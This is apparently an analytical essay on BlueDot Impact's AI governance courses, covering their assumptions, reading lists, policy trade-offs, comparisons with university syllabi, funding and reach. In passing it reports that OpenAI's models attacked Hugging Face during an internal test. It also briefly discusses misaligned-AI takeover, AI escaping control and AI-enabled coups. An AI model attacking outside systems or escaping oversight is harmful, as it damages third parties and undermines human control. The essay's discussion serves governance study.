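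Illinois, for example, will require annual audits from 2028. The law is based on the assumptions that catastrophic risks from frontier models need their own rules and that a state can oversee them. It also relies on the assumptions that there are enough competent independent auditors and that developers will show them what matters. Another assumption is that a yearly audit can catch a dangerous practice in time, although a developer may release several models between audits.

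CSET applied its questions to five American proposals from industry, universities, civil society, and federal and state governments. Most of them relied on skilled people and established processes and frameworks, but they differed on which techniques best reduce risk. CSET recommends acting on the assumptions that proposals share. A government could hire experts, for example, before deciding between licences and audits.

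That advice is sensible for hiring but works less well as a general rule. Proposals for governing frontier AI naturally assume that frontier AI needs governing, so their agreement on this is not evidence that it is true.

### The IAPS map of nine visions

The other, larger-scale tool is a comparison of "strategic visions", which are broad views of how the world could safely get through the arrival of powerful AI. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, written by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues for IAPS, compares nine of them. BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* shows them to participants on two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development. A single national AI project would sit in the government-controlled, centralised corner, and many competing companies would sit in the private, distributed corner.

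Each vision has red, yellow or green ratings for feasibility and for its effect on three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and concentration of power. The researchers describe these ratings as subjective.

The map connects beliefs to policies in two steps. Participants first answer the "cruxes", which are disputed questions such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change geopolitics. Their answers suggest a vision, and the vision suggests which policies to pursue. Some policies, such as better cybersecurity at AI companies, are desirable in almost all nine visions, whereas a larger American lead over China is less valuable in visions whose goal is to preserve an international balance of power. Comparing policies across visions helps participants identify what they would still support if their preferred vision turned out to be wrong.

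The map's nine visions cover a narrower range of opinion than their number may suggest. All of them address the same three severe risks, so none obviously suits someone who is more worried about fraud or job losses. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, an earlier map of the same kind, set out 15 perspectives, but these too came from people already working on long-term AI governance.

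### AI as a normal technology

By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, however well it does in tests, which would give institutions time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which they also call normal even though it transformed society. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked.

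"AI as Normal Technology" recommends reducing uncertainty about the risks and making society more resilient, so that it can absorb harm and recover. It warns that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and mean that attackers needed to hit fewer targets.

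"AI as Normal Technology" allows for rapid progress in AI research. It distinguishes between inventing new methods, building useful products from them and getting people to adopt those products, and argues that adoption is slow because people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast. Much of its disagreement with the alignment community is therefore about how quickly new AI abilities would change the world.

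They also argue that test results can exaggerate how useful a model is. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of bar exam takers, but practising law involves far more than answering exam questions.

The case for gradual change is strong for jobs and economic growth, which depend on millions of organisations changing how they work, but weaker for dangers that a single user or developer can cause. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not have prevented OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face during an internal test.

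*AI as Normal Technology* is optional in the 2026 course, and BlueDot Impact directs participants to the part on policy. Those who follow this advice learn what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend but may miss much of their argument about pace, the part that conflicts with the rest of the course. BlueDot Impact does point out that the recommendations are close to those of a core reading with a very different forecast, and asks where the two disagree.

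### Radical optionality

That core reading is an essay by two researchers at LawAI, a legal research institute. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to get the benefits while reducing the risks.
3. Governments will inevitably need to oversee a technology with such military importance.
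4. The necessary expertise and institutions take years to build.

The essay treats justifying the first assumption as beyond its scope. It argues that if all four are true, governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. It accepts a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money spent on a particular measure, because a 5 per cent chance of improving such a large transition would be worth far more.

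Most of their measures would cost companies little. They say the reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. After reporting, they would add audits and whistleblower protections. They would also let agencies, not legislatures, define which models a law covers, because a statutory definition can quickly become obsolete. California's vetoed bill SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

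Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium on frontier AI. They doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term risk, since authoritarian states would continue the research. They add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that a moratorium has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The first point is a good objection to a halt by democracies alone, but it does not apply to MIRI's treaty, which begins with an agreement between the United States and China.

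The answer to BlueDot Impact's question is partly about money. Narayanan and Kapoor could support the reporting rules, but a country that expects gradual change has no reason to spend almost without limit on preparing for sudden change. Winter and Bullock's own plan requires the danger to become clear while a government still has time to use its new powers, and an intelligence explosion might not allow that.

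### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the argument with growth rates. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold each year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends could support 25 times as many AI researchers each year:

2.5 × 10 = 25

Human research effort grows by only about 4 per cent a year. If AI did one hundredth as much research as people today and current growth rates continued, it would do about a quarter as much as people after one year and nearly six times as much after two. Institutions would have very little time between AI making a noticeable contribution to research and AI doing most of it. Forethought thinks it likely that advanced AI will eventually produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

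People and governments would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If AI research sped up tenfold, those 15 days would bring as much progress as five months do now.

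The weakest step in the argument is the inference that more research effort will produce more progress. Twenty-five times as many AI researchers might have the same few ideas, or wait for the same chips to test them. Forethought itself expects smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. BlueDot Impact pairs Forethought's article with competing models of research automation from CSET and OpenAI's account of its own workflows. It tells participants to look for places where people and computing power are still bottlenecks.

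In BlueDot Impact's *Governance Under Acceleration*, participants assume that an intelligence explosion has begun. They choose the proposal they find most convincing and identify which part would fail first. They then redesign the proposal, perhaps by adding rules that expire or conditions that trigger stronger action, and write a page on what it would need to keep working and what the trade-offs would be.

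It is fair to test a policy by assuming very fast AI progress. Engineers calculate how a bridge would behave in a flood without predicting one, and the exercise also asks what participants would change if progress proved slower or more uneven. But a proposal that fails the test may still be the best one if progress is slower. In May 2026, BlueDot Impact's *State of Play at the Frontier* began with a reading called *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*. Participants who hear about very fast progress from the first week to the last could easily start treating it as a forecast.

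### Who could use AI to seize power

Forethought disagrees with the view that everything depends on alignment. It is also concerned about "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one person, nobody would be left to refuse. Successful alignment would not prevent this and could make it easier, because the systems would reliably do what their operator wanted.

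Dafoe listed durable totalitarian rule among his four sources of catastrophe in 2018, so the concern is newer to the courses than to the field. The longest treatment of it in the 2026 course, *AI-Enabled Coups*, is optional, although BlueDot Impact tells anyone who has not read it to do so. All students still encounter the subject, because the IAPS map rates every vision on the concentration of power.

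The premise that AI could enable a coup conflicts with several of the others, because it supports wider access to powerful models, whereas concern about misuse supports central control. Forethought recommends distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

BlueDot Impact uses an essay by Richard Ngo to bring out the conflict. The essay argues that, for agents in general, centralised ones are more efficient and distributed ones are more robust. BlueDot Impact applies this to governments and warns that the natural response to readings on acceleration and coups is to monitor everything and strengthen institutions, which can itself lead to abuse. Participants then have to say who would oversee the overseers in their own proposals. This is especially hard to answer for compute governance tools,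 which a government could use against its opponents.

### Nielsen on dangerous knowledge

*ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal*, an essay by the physicist Michael Nielsen, rejects the sixth premise. If he is right, giving more people access is also dangerous. According to BlueDot Impact's summary, he thinks the fundamental danger is the power that a deep understanding of reality gives to whoever has it, rather than AI that escapes control. A system that understood biology or physics far better than people do might discover "recipes for ruin", which would let anyone who learned them cause enormous harm. A system under human control could find these recipes as easily as one that had escaped it. Regulating how companies deploy a model would not erase the knowledge people had already gained from it.

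*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), a companion piece, opens with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they thought would contribute little turned out to be powerful fuel. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. This happened because the designers were wrong about the physics, not because anyone disobeyed an order or a machine had the wrong goal.

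Regulation can still be useful if Nielsen's argument is right. The basic principles of nuclear weapons have been public for decades, but few countries have built them, because doing so also requires uranium or plutonium, and other governments watch who gets these materials. The argument is strongest for recipes that require only ordinary equipment and modest skill. In biology, a government might still be able to control the sale of synthetic DNA or laboratory machines after the knowledge had spread. Limits on training AI models could also delay the discovery of new recipes.

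One alternative Nielsen names is defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. A policy agenda for it was already a core reading in 2024–25. Nielsen does not think he has solved the problem, and BlueDot Impact quotes him as writing "I don't see a full through line to this working". In March 2026, his essay was still optional in BlueDot Impact's *Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit*. The organisers later made it a core reading and now ask participants what it would mean for every proposal evaluated since the third unit.

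### Which policies need which premises

Policies differ greatly in how much they ask people to believe.

| Policy | What has to be true | What can remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | AI systems sometimes fail in ways that officials should know about | How hard alignment is, how soon AI will advance, whether there is a race |
| Protecting models from theft | Some models would be dangerous or valuable in the wrong hands | Whether AI could escape control |
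| Licensing frontier developers | Severe dangers can arise before release, few developers can create them, and tests can find them | Whether an intelligence explosion is likely |
| Export controls to keep a lead | Chips are decisive, rivals would be less careful, and the leader would use the time for safety | Whether alignment takes months or only weeks longer |
| Global moratorium | Dangerous AI may arrive soon, alignment may not be ready, the danger outweighs the benefits of continuing, and governments can find and stop violators | Whether misaligned AI or a human would cause the disaster |

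Incident reporting requires the fewest assumptions about risk. Airlines report near misses because investigators can use the reports to prevent crashes, even though nobody thinks aircraft threaten civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor could support AI incident reporting for the same reason, while people who expect superintelligence within a few years could support it as an early warning. This may help explain why reporting has advanced further in law than licensing.

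The case for a moratorium depends on several claims all being true. Its supporters also have to reject the alternatives, as Barnett and Scher do. They compare four possible futures and judge that only one, in which countries build and then use the ability to halt dangerous AI, avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

Someone who gives each of the four conditions in the table an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). For incident reporting, that person needs to believe only one claim, which they could hardly doubt after the Hugging Face attack.

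This calculation understates the case for a moratorium in two ways. First, the conditions are connected, since alignment is less likely to be ready if dangerous AI arrives sooner, so the chance that all of them hold could be higher. Second, a 41 per cent chance that a halt would prevent extinction could easily justify one, while a policy that is almost certain to work may achieve very little. Incident reporting depends on few premises partly because it does not prohibit any activity.

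A halt has downsides too, and participants who study the question read Bostrom on what a delay would mean for people alive now. They also read Joe Carlsmith's *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety*, in which the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic overall. He adds that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

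*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, a core reading in 2024–25, treats two of the premises as variables: how hard alignment is and how much time is left. Countries do best to develop AI cooperatively if alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time. Seeking a strategic lead becomes more attractive if cooperation looks unlikely and either time is short or alignment is moderately hard, although this strategy carries the most risk of its own. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the least viable of the three.

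The strategy for the worst case is also the hardest to carry out. The paper is still a useful model for teaching, because participants who disagree about alignment can see exactly where their disagreement changes the policy.

### Does a course have to justify its subject?

Every introductory course has to start from some problem. A course on treating cancer does not first prove that cancer matters more than heart disease, and students who would rather study heart disease can take another course. BlueDot Impact is open about its subject, and in about 40 hours it cannot settle every dispute about AI before turning to policy.

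This defence works well for the choice of topic but less well for premises that determine which solutions look reasonable. A student can study cancer without accepting that surgery is better than drugs, but someone who assumes that a few developers matter most will naturally favour rules aimed at those developers. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI carry assumptions about risk and could narrow the alternatives that policymakers consider. A course that prepares people for policy jobs could have this effect.

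A course at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center begins instead with three communities: accelerationists, who expect AI to improve life dramatically; "safetyists", who worry about catastrophe; and sceptics, who doubt claims that AI will be transformative and want attention on existing problems. At the Harvard Kennedy School, an introductory course with no prerequisites covers harms ranging from privacy and fairness problems to AGI and weapons of mass destruction. By contrast, a draft syllabus from AISST, Harvard's student AI safety group, is close to BlueDot Impact's 2023 course. It shares three of its four main first-week readings with that course, and its second week is about the risks of advanced AI.

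Starting with a comparison of rival camps' worldviews also leaves less time for learning how inspectors might check a data centre. BlueDot Impact could make a smaller change by assigning the forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* as core reading alongside Forethought's. Participants would then read two accounts of how fast the world might change before they had to design a policy for the faster one.

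## Which policy ideas came from outside the alignment community

Most of the policies in the governance courses are older than the alignment community. Governments were inspecting nuclear reactors, restricting exports and making manufacturers pay for injuries long before AI safety courses existed. BlueDot Impact has readily borrowed such policies, but it has given much less space to outsiders who see the problem with AI differently.

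### Borrowed tools and rival accounts

Some ideas from outside the alignment community are tools for a problem that the course has already chosen. Chip inspections, for instance, come from arms control, and a participant can support them without changing their mind about why AI is dangerous. Other ideas come from a rival account, in which the main danger is that employers, banks and police forces use unreliable software on people who can't challenge the results. If so, the victims are different, other regulators matter, and much of the harm has already happened.

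One way to tell a tool from a rival account is by how much of the course would have to change if participants accepted the idea. A participant who decides that insurers would do a better job than auditors has to rewrite only one proposal. Michael Nielsen's essay, the clearest rival account in the 2026 core readings, argues that dangerous knowledge matters more than control. Accepting that means reconsidering nearly all the proposals, as BlueDot Impact asks participants to do. But Nielsen is also worried about catastrophe, so he does not challenge the course's priorities in the way that a reading on biased hiring software would.

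The distinction can blur because policy tools come with assumptions. Strategists developed export controls and deterrence to deal with hostile states. A researcher who worries only about alignment has no reason to care whether the laboratory that loses control of its AI is American or Chinese. But once a course adopts these tools, which country is ahead matters a great deal, as it did in the 2023 course's plan for a cautious coalition.

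### Where the tools came from

National security studies probably contributed the most. Ben Buchanan wrote *The AI Triad* for people in that field, but the podcast version of the course, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, introduces it only as a framework for understanding what powers machine learning. The 2024–25 unit on policy tools opened with a CSET "playbook" for technology and national security, according to BlueDot Impact. Deterrence by sabotage, a core topic in 2026, adapts Cold War strategy. The optional reading on getting technical experts into government quickly is also about national security crises, and covers security clearances as well as hiring.

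The idea of using inspections to verify AI agreements came from arms control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) draws lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Biological Weapons Convention, and New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies also have a lot of proprietary information, so AI inspections could face the same objection. According to the paper, governments are likely to accept more openness if they think the risk is greater. An inspection plan may therefore depend on first persuading leaders of the danger, before discussing equipment.

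The IAEA reserves some seats on its Board of Governors for particular regions, and the paper also suggests that an AI body would likewise have to represent global interests while recognising the leading AI powers. The courses have paid much more attention to the agency's inspectors than to its board.

Safety engineering contributed standards and the practice of ranking safeguards. In 2024–25 participants read a guide for British policymakers from two research centres, one of which specialises in extreme risks. According to BlueDot Impact, the guide divides the life of an AI system into design and testing, deployment, and longer-term spread, then ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least preferable. Workplace safety officers similarly prefer removing a dangerous machine to fitting a guard, and fitting a guard to handing out gloves. The guide favours acting at the stage where a risk first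 appears. For AI, that often means regulating the developer, which suits a course about frontier models.

The same unit included a reading on resilience and adaptation, which takes a different approach by covering how society can cope with AI systems that already exist. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building flood defences. These ideas would also be useful to someone who expects AI to cause many medium-sized problems but no catastrophe.

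Liability law can be a tool or part of a rival account, depending on the injury. BlueDot Impact's optional readings apply it to disasters too expensive for any company to pay for. At Stanford, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) assigns a 70-page article on "large libel models", about who is responsible when a chatbot produces a false and damaging statement about a real person. Courts have handled defamation for centuries and can set damages for it. The safety courses apply liability where courts have the least experience, to injuries such as a small chance of a pandemic.

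More recently, AI safety education has drawn on political science to study when laws can pass. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a "policy window" opens when a problem has the public's attention, a workable solution is ready, and the politics are favourable. BlueDot Impact's 2026 course assigns Anton Leicht's map of the windows for federal AI legislation through 2027. In an optional essay, Miles Brundage argues that policymakers missed the 2025 window and that AI policy is now a matter of triage.

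The Hugging Face incident fits Kingdon's theory quite well. Members of Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which would have been difficult without at least an idea ready. But the theory is not a way to judge which bill deserves to pass. A trade union, for example, could use Leicht's calendar to campaign for a law against automated dismissals.

### Counting the readings

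A rough count of the core readings shows how far the organisers went outside the alignment community for their texts. The rule is as follows:

- Each reading belongs to the organisation that published it. If the author posted it on a personal site or as a preprint, it belongs to the lead author's main employer at the time.
- The alignment community includes BlueDot Impact itself, effective altruist organisations and forums, and groups that work mainly on catastrophic risks.
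- Companies that develop frontier AI have their own category, and everybody else counts as "elsewhere".

To keep the versions comparable, the count excludes the career units and the introductions to machine learning. For 2023 it uses the list in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. For 2026 it covers the first four units except the exercise on Plans S and A, whose readings come mainly from the alignment community.

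| | 2023 course | 2024–25 course | 2026 course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment community | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| AI companies | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Elsewhere | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Publisher unclear | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 32 | 24 |

On these figures, the alignment community's share fell from 71 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2024–25 and 46 per cent in 2026. It fell partly because BlueDot Impact wrote less of the material itself. BlueDot wrote seven of the 28 readings in 2023, about four in 2024–25, and apparently none of those counted in 2026. Excluding BlueDot's texts, the community's share was 62 per cent in 2023, 39 per cent in 2024–25 and 46 per cent in 2026.

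Many of the readings from elsewhere are doubtful examples of outside ideas. In 2023 they included Yonadav Shavit's inspection plan, counted because he was at Harvard; a blog post by Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley; and a talk Vael Gates gave while at Stanford. All three were already working on the dangers of advanced AI. The 2024–25 readings included Dafoe's chapter in an Oxford University Press handbook, Holden Karnofsky's article for the Carnegie Endowment and a piece in *Time* by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. These show well-known members of the alignment community writing for a wider audience, rather than the course drawing on outsiders' ideas.

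CSET is harder to classify. It is a university centre that does ordinary security research, but it started with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close links to effective altruism. Counting CSET and the six readings above as part of the alignment community would reduce the number from elsewhere to two in 2023, six in 2024–25 and five in 2026.

Other sources could be reclassified in the opposite direction. Epoch AI mostly measures trends in AI, and LawAI is a legal research institute. Counting their three readings as coming from outside the alignment community would raise the 2026 total for outside readings from nine to twelve, or half of all readings that year. So the count supports the claim that the 2023 course relied heavily on the alignment community, but it depends too much on how sources are classified to show much about the later change.

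It is also a poor guide to where ideas began. BlueDot Impact's own text on historical treaties counts as alignment community material, although nearly all the events it describes happened before the community existed. A news article that repeats an alignment researcher's argument counts as outside material. Every reading also has the same weight, whether it takes five minutes or an hour.

In 2026, the mix of sources also depends on which question a participant chooses in the fifth unit of BlueDot Impact's course. At least four of the six core readings on the open-model question come from outside the alignment community, including an academic framework for measuring harm and a Stanford report on Chinese models. Participants who choose the question about slowing development get a policy from Anthropic, OpenAI's account of its own pacing, and a statement by laboratory employees.

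### AI ethics as a rival account

AI ethics is the study of whether AI systems treat people fairly and who is responsible when they don't. Intergovernmental bodies adopted many of its ideas. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024, and BlueDot Impact reports that 43 governments adhere to them. They cover how to build trustworthy AI and what governments should do nationally and in cooperation with each other. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has four core values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, and 193 countries agreed to it.

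Both documents support human oversight and safe systems, which safety researchers would also want. But they are based on human rights, and most of the harms they address come from organisations using AI on people. A system that does exactly what its operator wants can still violate UNESCO's principles, for example by helping a government carry out social scoring of its citizens.

BlueDot Impact made both texts optional in 2024–25. This is reasonable, since neither is binding and a principle such as fairness gives little guidance to an official deciding whether a company may release a model. But the Bletchley Declaration, a short statement on frontier risks by governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, was also optional, so the organisers may simply have thought that declarations were poor teaching material.

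The research behind the principles is more precise than the principles. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, cite an investigation which found that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was significantly more likely to mistakenly label black defendants as high-risk than white ones. The program's maker replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. Persily and colleagues assign a 2016 proof by Jon Kleinberg and others that helps explain how both sides could be right.

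Suppose a program assesses 100 people in each of two groups. In group A, 50 people would reoffend, and in group B, 20 would. In each group, the program flags 80 per cent of those who would reoffend and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't, so its error rates are the same for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged by mistake | 10 | 16 |
| Flags that are correct | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 16 ÷ 32 = 50% |

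A judge who trusted the flag equally for both groups would be wrong about group B half the time. The designers could make the flags equally reliable, but then the error rates would differ. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly, no score can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, so a legislature or court has to choose one.

A test for dangerous biology skills can miss some dangerous models or hold back some safe ones, and how many of each error frontier AI regulators should accept is a political question. People who audit lending and hiring software have argued about similar choices for years. Participants in a safety course could learn from them without deciding that bias matters more than extinction.

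### What the courses leave out

BlueDot Impact's FAQ for its 2026 course includes the question "Is this corporate AI governance or AI ethics?" BlueDot answers that the course focuses on frontier AI and AGI and "is not a course on corporate compliance or internal AI-use policies." The answer doesn't mention ethics, so it rules ethics out only by implication.

*POL 52801*, a Purdue University course by Schiff and Shankar (2026), covers how organisations govern their own use of AI. Fiesler, who teaches an AI course for the University of Colorado Boulder, explains how incentives and limited resources cause companies' responsible AI efforts to fall short. A frontier safety policy can fail for the same reasons, so the topic overlaps with BlueDot Impact's subject more than its exclusion suggests.

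None of the core readings counted has a title about fairness, privacy, copyright or jobs. Titles are weak evidence, and some of the general surveys of risk and regulation surely touch on these subjects. Still, a participant could finish any version without reading anything devoted to any of them.

Market power is a stranger omission, because the 2026 course spends so much time on concentrated power. Its readings cover the extreme case, where a small group uses AI to take over a government. Competition law deals with an earlier stage, when one company buys its rivals or controls something they need. Persily and colleagues cover how access to computing power and data can entrench a few companies, and what regulators might do about it. Preventing monopolies would not stop every coup, but a government that can't restrain a dominant company before it has superintelligence will probably find it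 harder afterward.

The courses also include little about countries without frontier developers. In 2024–25, BlueDot Impact offered optional readings on responsible AI in the global South, the "governance divide" between countries, and a more global agenda for trustworthy AI. The 2026 course covers the United States, Britain, the EU, China and international coordination.

BlueDot Impact (2024) said it analysed Chinese policy in a more structured way than other governments' policies because it expected participants to know less about how China makes policy. That is a good reason, but it applies at least as well to India, Brazil or Kenya, so the organisers presumably chose China because it also builds frontier models.

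### How university courses divide the subject

Stanford's course has 20 lectures in ten weeks and no prerequisites. Its instructors come from law, political science and computer science. In the first session, students read *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which is optional for BlueDot Impact's participants. Bias, disinformation and privacy each get a lecture before the course reaches regulation. Existential risk comes mainly in the last lecture, whose readings include *Superintelligence Strategy* and a short story by Ursula Le Guin.

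The reading lists overlap more than this order suggests. At least nine works on Stanford's list also appear in the 2024–25 or 2026 courses, including Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a summary of the EU's AI Act and a paper on the effects of open models. Stanford tends to pair critics of a policy with its supporters. In the lecture on American law, for instance, students read Sara Hooker's case against compute thresholds and Heim and Koessler's case for them. A single lecture covers both compute governance, including inspections of data centres, and the centres' energy use and carbon emissions.

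Stanford also devotes a full lecture to the rest of the world. The readings cover China, India, Singapore and Africa, and how countries outside the main AI powers could help develop and govern the technology. One of the lecture's questions is whether regional approaches are converging on shared rules or producing a more fragmented system.

Harvard Kennedy School's *DPI-685* covers a similarly wide range of harms and treats evaluations as governance tools, much as BlueDot Impact's first unit does. Harvard Law School's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* is the closest in subject because it also covers frontier AI. Its subtitle, *The AI Triad*, refers to the accelerationists, "safetyists" and sceptics of the Berkman Klein Center course, not to Buchanan's triad. Guests represent each camp, and students compare the camps' assumptions before designing a policy.

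Weuts and six colleagues, who work in Europe, China and the Philippines, propose a curriculum organised around five ways AI systems fail: bad data, badly chosen goals, poor performance in new situations, misuse by people, and weak oversight. One of their examples is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It associated asthma with lower risk because doctors had treated asthmatic patients aggressively, and more of them survived as a result. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put asthmatic patients in danger.

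An alignment researcher would recognise the problem, because the model did well on its measured task but missed what the doctors needed to know. BlueDot Impact's 2023 course used a simulated robot arm to teach a related lesson about badly specified goals. The hospital example leads more naturally to questions about patients, doctors and medical regulators, and the robot arm to questions about what a much more capable system might do.

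Weuts and colleagues also borrow from the alignment community, discussing Bostrom's argument about resource-seeking agents and research on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. But their coverage of Chinese law is mainly about personal data and intellectual property, such as when a company needs "separate consent" to share someone's information. BlueDot Impact participants learn instead how China sets standards for AI safety.

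| Course | Starting point | Fairness, privacy and jobs | Countries without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | Evidence about frontier models | No dedicated core readings | No dedicated core readings |
| Stanford | Competing visions of AI's future | Lectures on each | One lecture |
| Harvard Kennedy School | Broad survey of AI governance | Included | Some coverage of laws outside the US and EU |
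| Harvard Law School | Three rival camps | Existing harms, mainly through the sceptics | Not mentioned in the description |
| Weuts and colleagues | Failures of AI systems in use | Fairness and privacy are central | Mainly through UNESCO's principles |

### Specialism or narrow view?

Defenders of the narrow focus can point out that advanced AI is a large enough subject for its own course. *Advanced AI Governance* treats it as a separate area of research, with its own questions about how the technology might develop and what could go wrong. BlueDot Impact's course has 40 hours, and spending a few of them on each neglected harm would leave little time for anything else. Stanford assigns 218 pages of reading for its single lecture on bias. Universities already teach fairness and privacy, but few places teach people how to read a system card or question a plan for pausing AI development.

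The main objection is that the course can shape what its graduates think governance is. From 2021 to 2025 its title implied that it covered AI governance in general, and a newcomer might not have noticed how much was missing. Weuts and colleagues criticise universities for a similar division, in which engineers learn to build AI, social scientists to assess it and lawyers to govern it, with little contact between them. They want ethics taught alongside technical material. BlueDot Impact also separates alignment and governance into different courses, and its governance course no longer includes an introduction to machine learning.

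Renaming the course *Frontier AI Governance* answered part of this objection, since applicants can now see what it covers. The new name does less for graduates who take government jobs. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers both hiring software and the most capable general-purpose models, so an official who works on the models will also deal with colleagues, budgets and political opponents involved in regulating uses such as hiring.

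The defence for omitting a subject is strong when the subject has little to do with catastrophe, as with copyright, but much weaker when it would help with a problem the course itself is concerned with. Competition law, for example, would help with concentrated power, and fairness research would help with designing tests.

MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict computing clusters even in countries that have never trained a frontier model. Their governments would have to accept inspectors and give up possible benefits to prevent a danger that companies elsewhere created. Negotiators would need to know what those governments want in return.

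## Who uses the courses and what is known about their effects

The gaps in BlueDot Impact's governance course matter more if many of its graduates go on to make policy. BlueDot reports that its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022. The organization trained 900 people in 2023, when it added governance and biosecurity, and 3,500 in 2024. By late 2026 the total for all subjects had passed 10,000.

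These figures are rough. In *Who we are*, which sets out plans for 2024, BlueDot Impact claims more than 2,000 graduates of the AI safety courses since 2022, but the yearly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1,300. None of the totals separates governance from the other subjects.

### Costs and funders

AI Safety Fundamentals put the cost of its 2024 governance course at roughly £600 per participant. At the end, participants could pay what they thought the course was worth, but philanthropy covered the cost. The main known funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* records a grant of $388,890 in June 2023, and a second grant a month later was about $1.5 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, the next grant was about $5 million over two years, though Longterm Wiki's copy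 of the record gives $2.5 million after a change in February 2025. The largest grant, recorded by Good Ventures, was $25.6 million over three years.

BlueDot Impact said in a job advert that it had raised $35 million from Open Philanthropy, including the large grant, which it dated to July 2025. It now reports having raised $71 million in total, but does not name the donors on its *About us* page. BlueDot no longer spends its money only on teaching. It has awarded $12.6 million in grants, and it offers people $20,000 to $200,000 to leave their jobs and move into the field. Dividing the total raised by the number of participants would therefore greatly overstate what a course costs per participant.

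### Copies of the reading list

At the start of 2024, BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula without much encouragement. That year Michelle Nie taught AI governance at Sciences Po in Paris with slides and activities made to accompany the 2023 reading list, then published them for others to adapt. Harvard's student group, AISST, modified the list, and BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, based its policy fellowship on Harvard's version. AISTR's *First Introduction Session* describes another programme that was modelled on BlueDot's and received nearly twice as many applications as it had places.

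Other organisers treat the course as preparation for further study. AIGS, a Canadian group, recommends taking it before its own course on Canadian policy. The Deep Dive course is for people who have finished an introduction and want to study international regulation in more depth. It assigns two to four hours of reading before each of its eight main sessions. The MIT student group's spring 2026 curriculum, by contrast, is mostly technical and covers governance in a single unit.

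The NHS Learning Hub, a training site for British health workers, has listed BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025) since August 2025. The listing had no ratings, so it is only weak evidence that anyone in the health service took the course.

Older versions of BlueDot's course remain in use because other groups copied them. The Berkeley syllabus includes readings from 2025, but it still starts with Buchanan's *AI Triad* and a video about neural networks, then turns to catastrophic risks, much as BlueDot's course did in 2023. BlueDot's later redesigns therefore reach only some of the people who study its material.

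### What the job figures can support

BlueDot Impact advertises its 2026 governance course with a list of places where alumni work, such as OpenAI, the European Commission, the United Nations and NATO. The list also includes technical research groups, so it probably covers graduates of every course. It gives no numbers. Someone who already worked at the Commission when they enrolled would count the same as someone hired there afterwards, and BlueDot deliberately recruits people who already work in policy.

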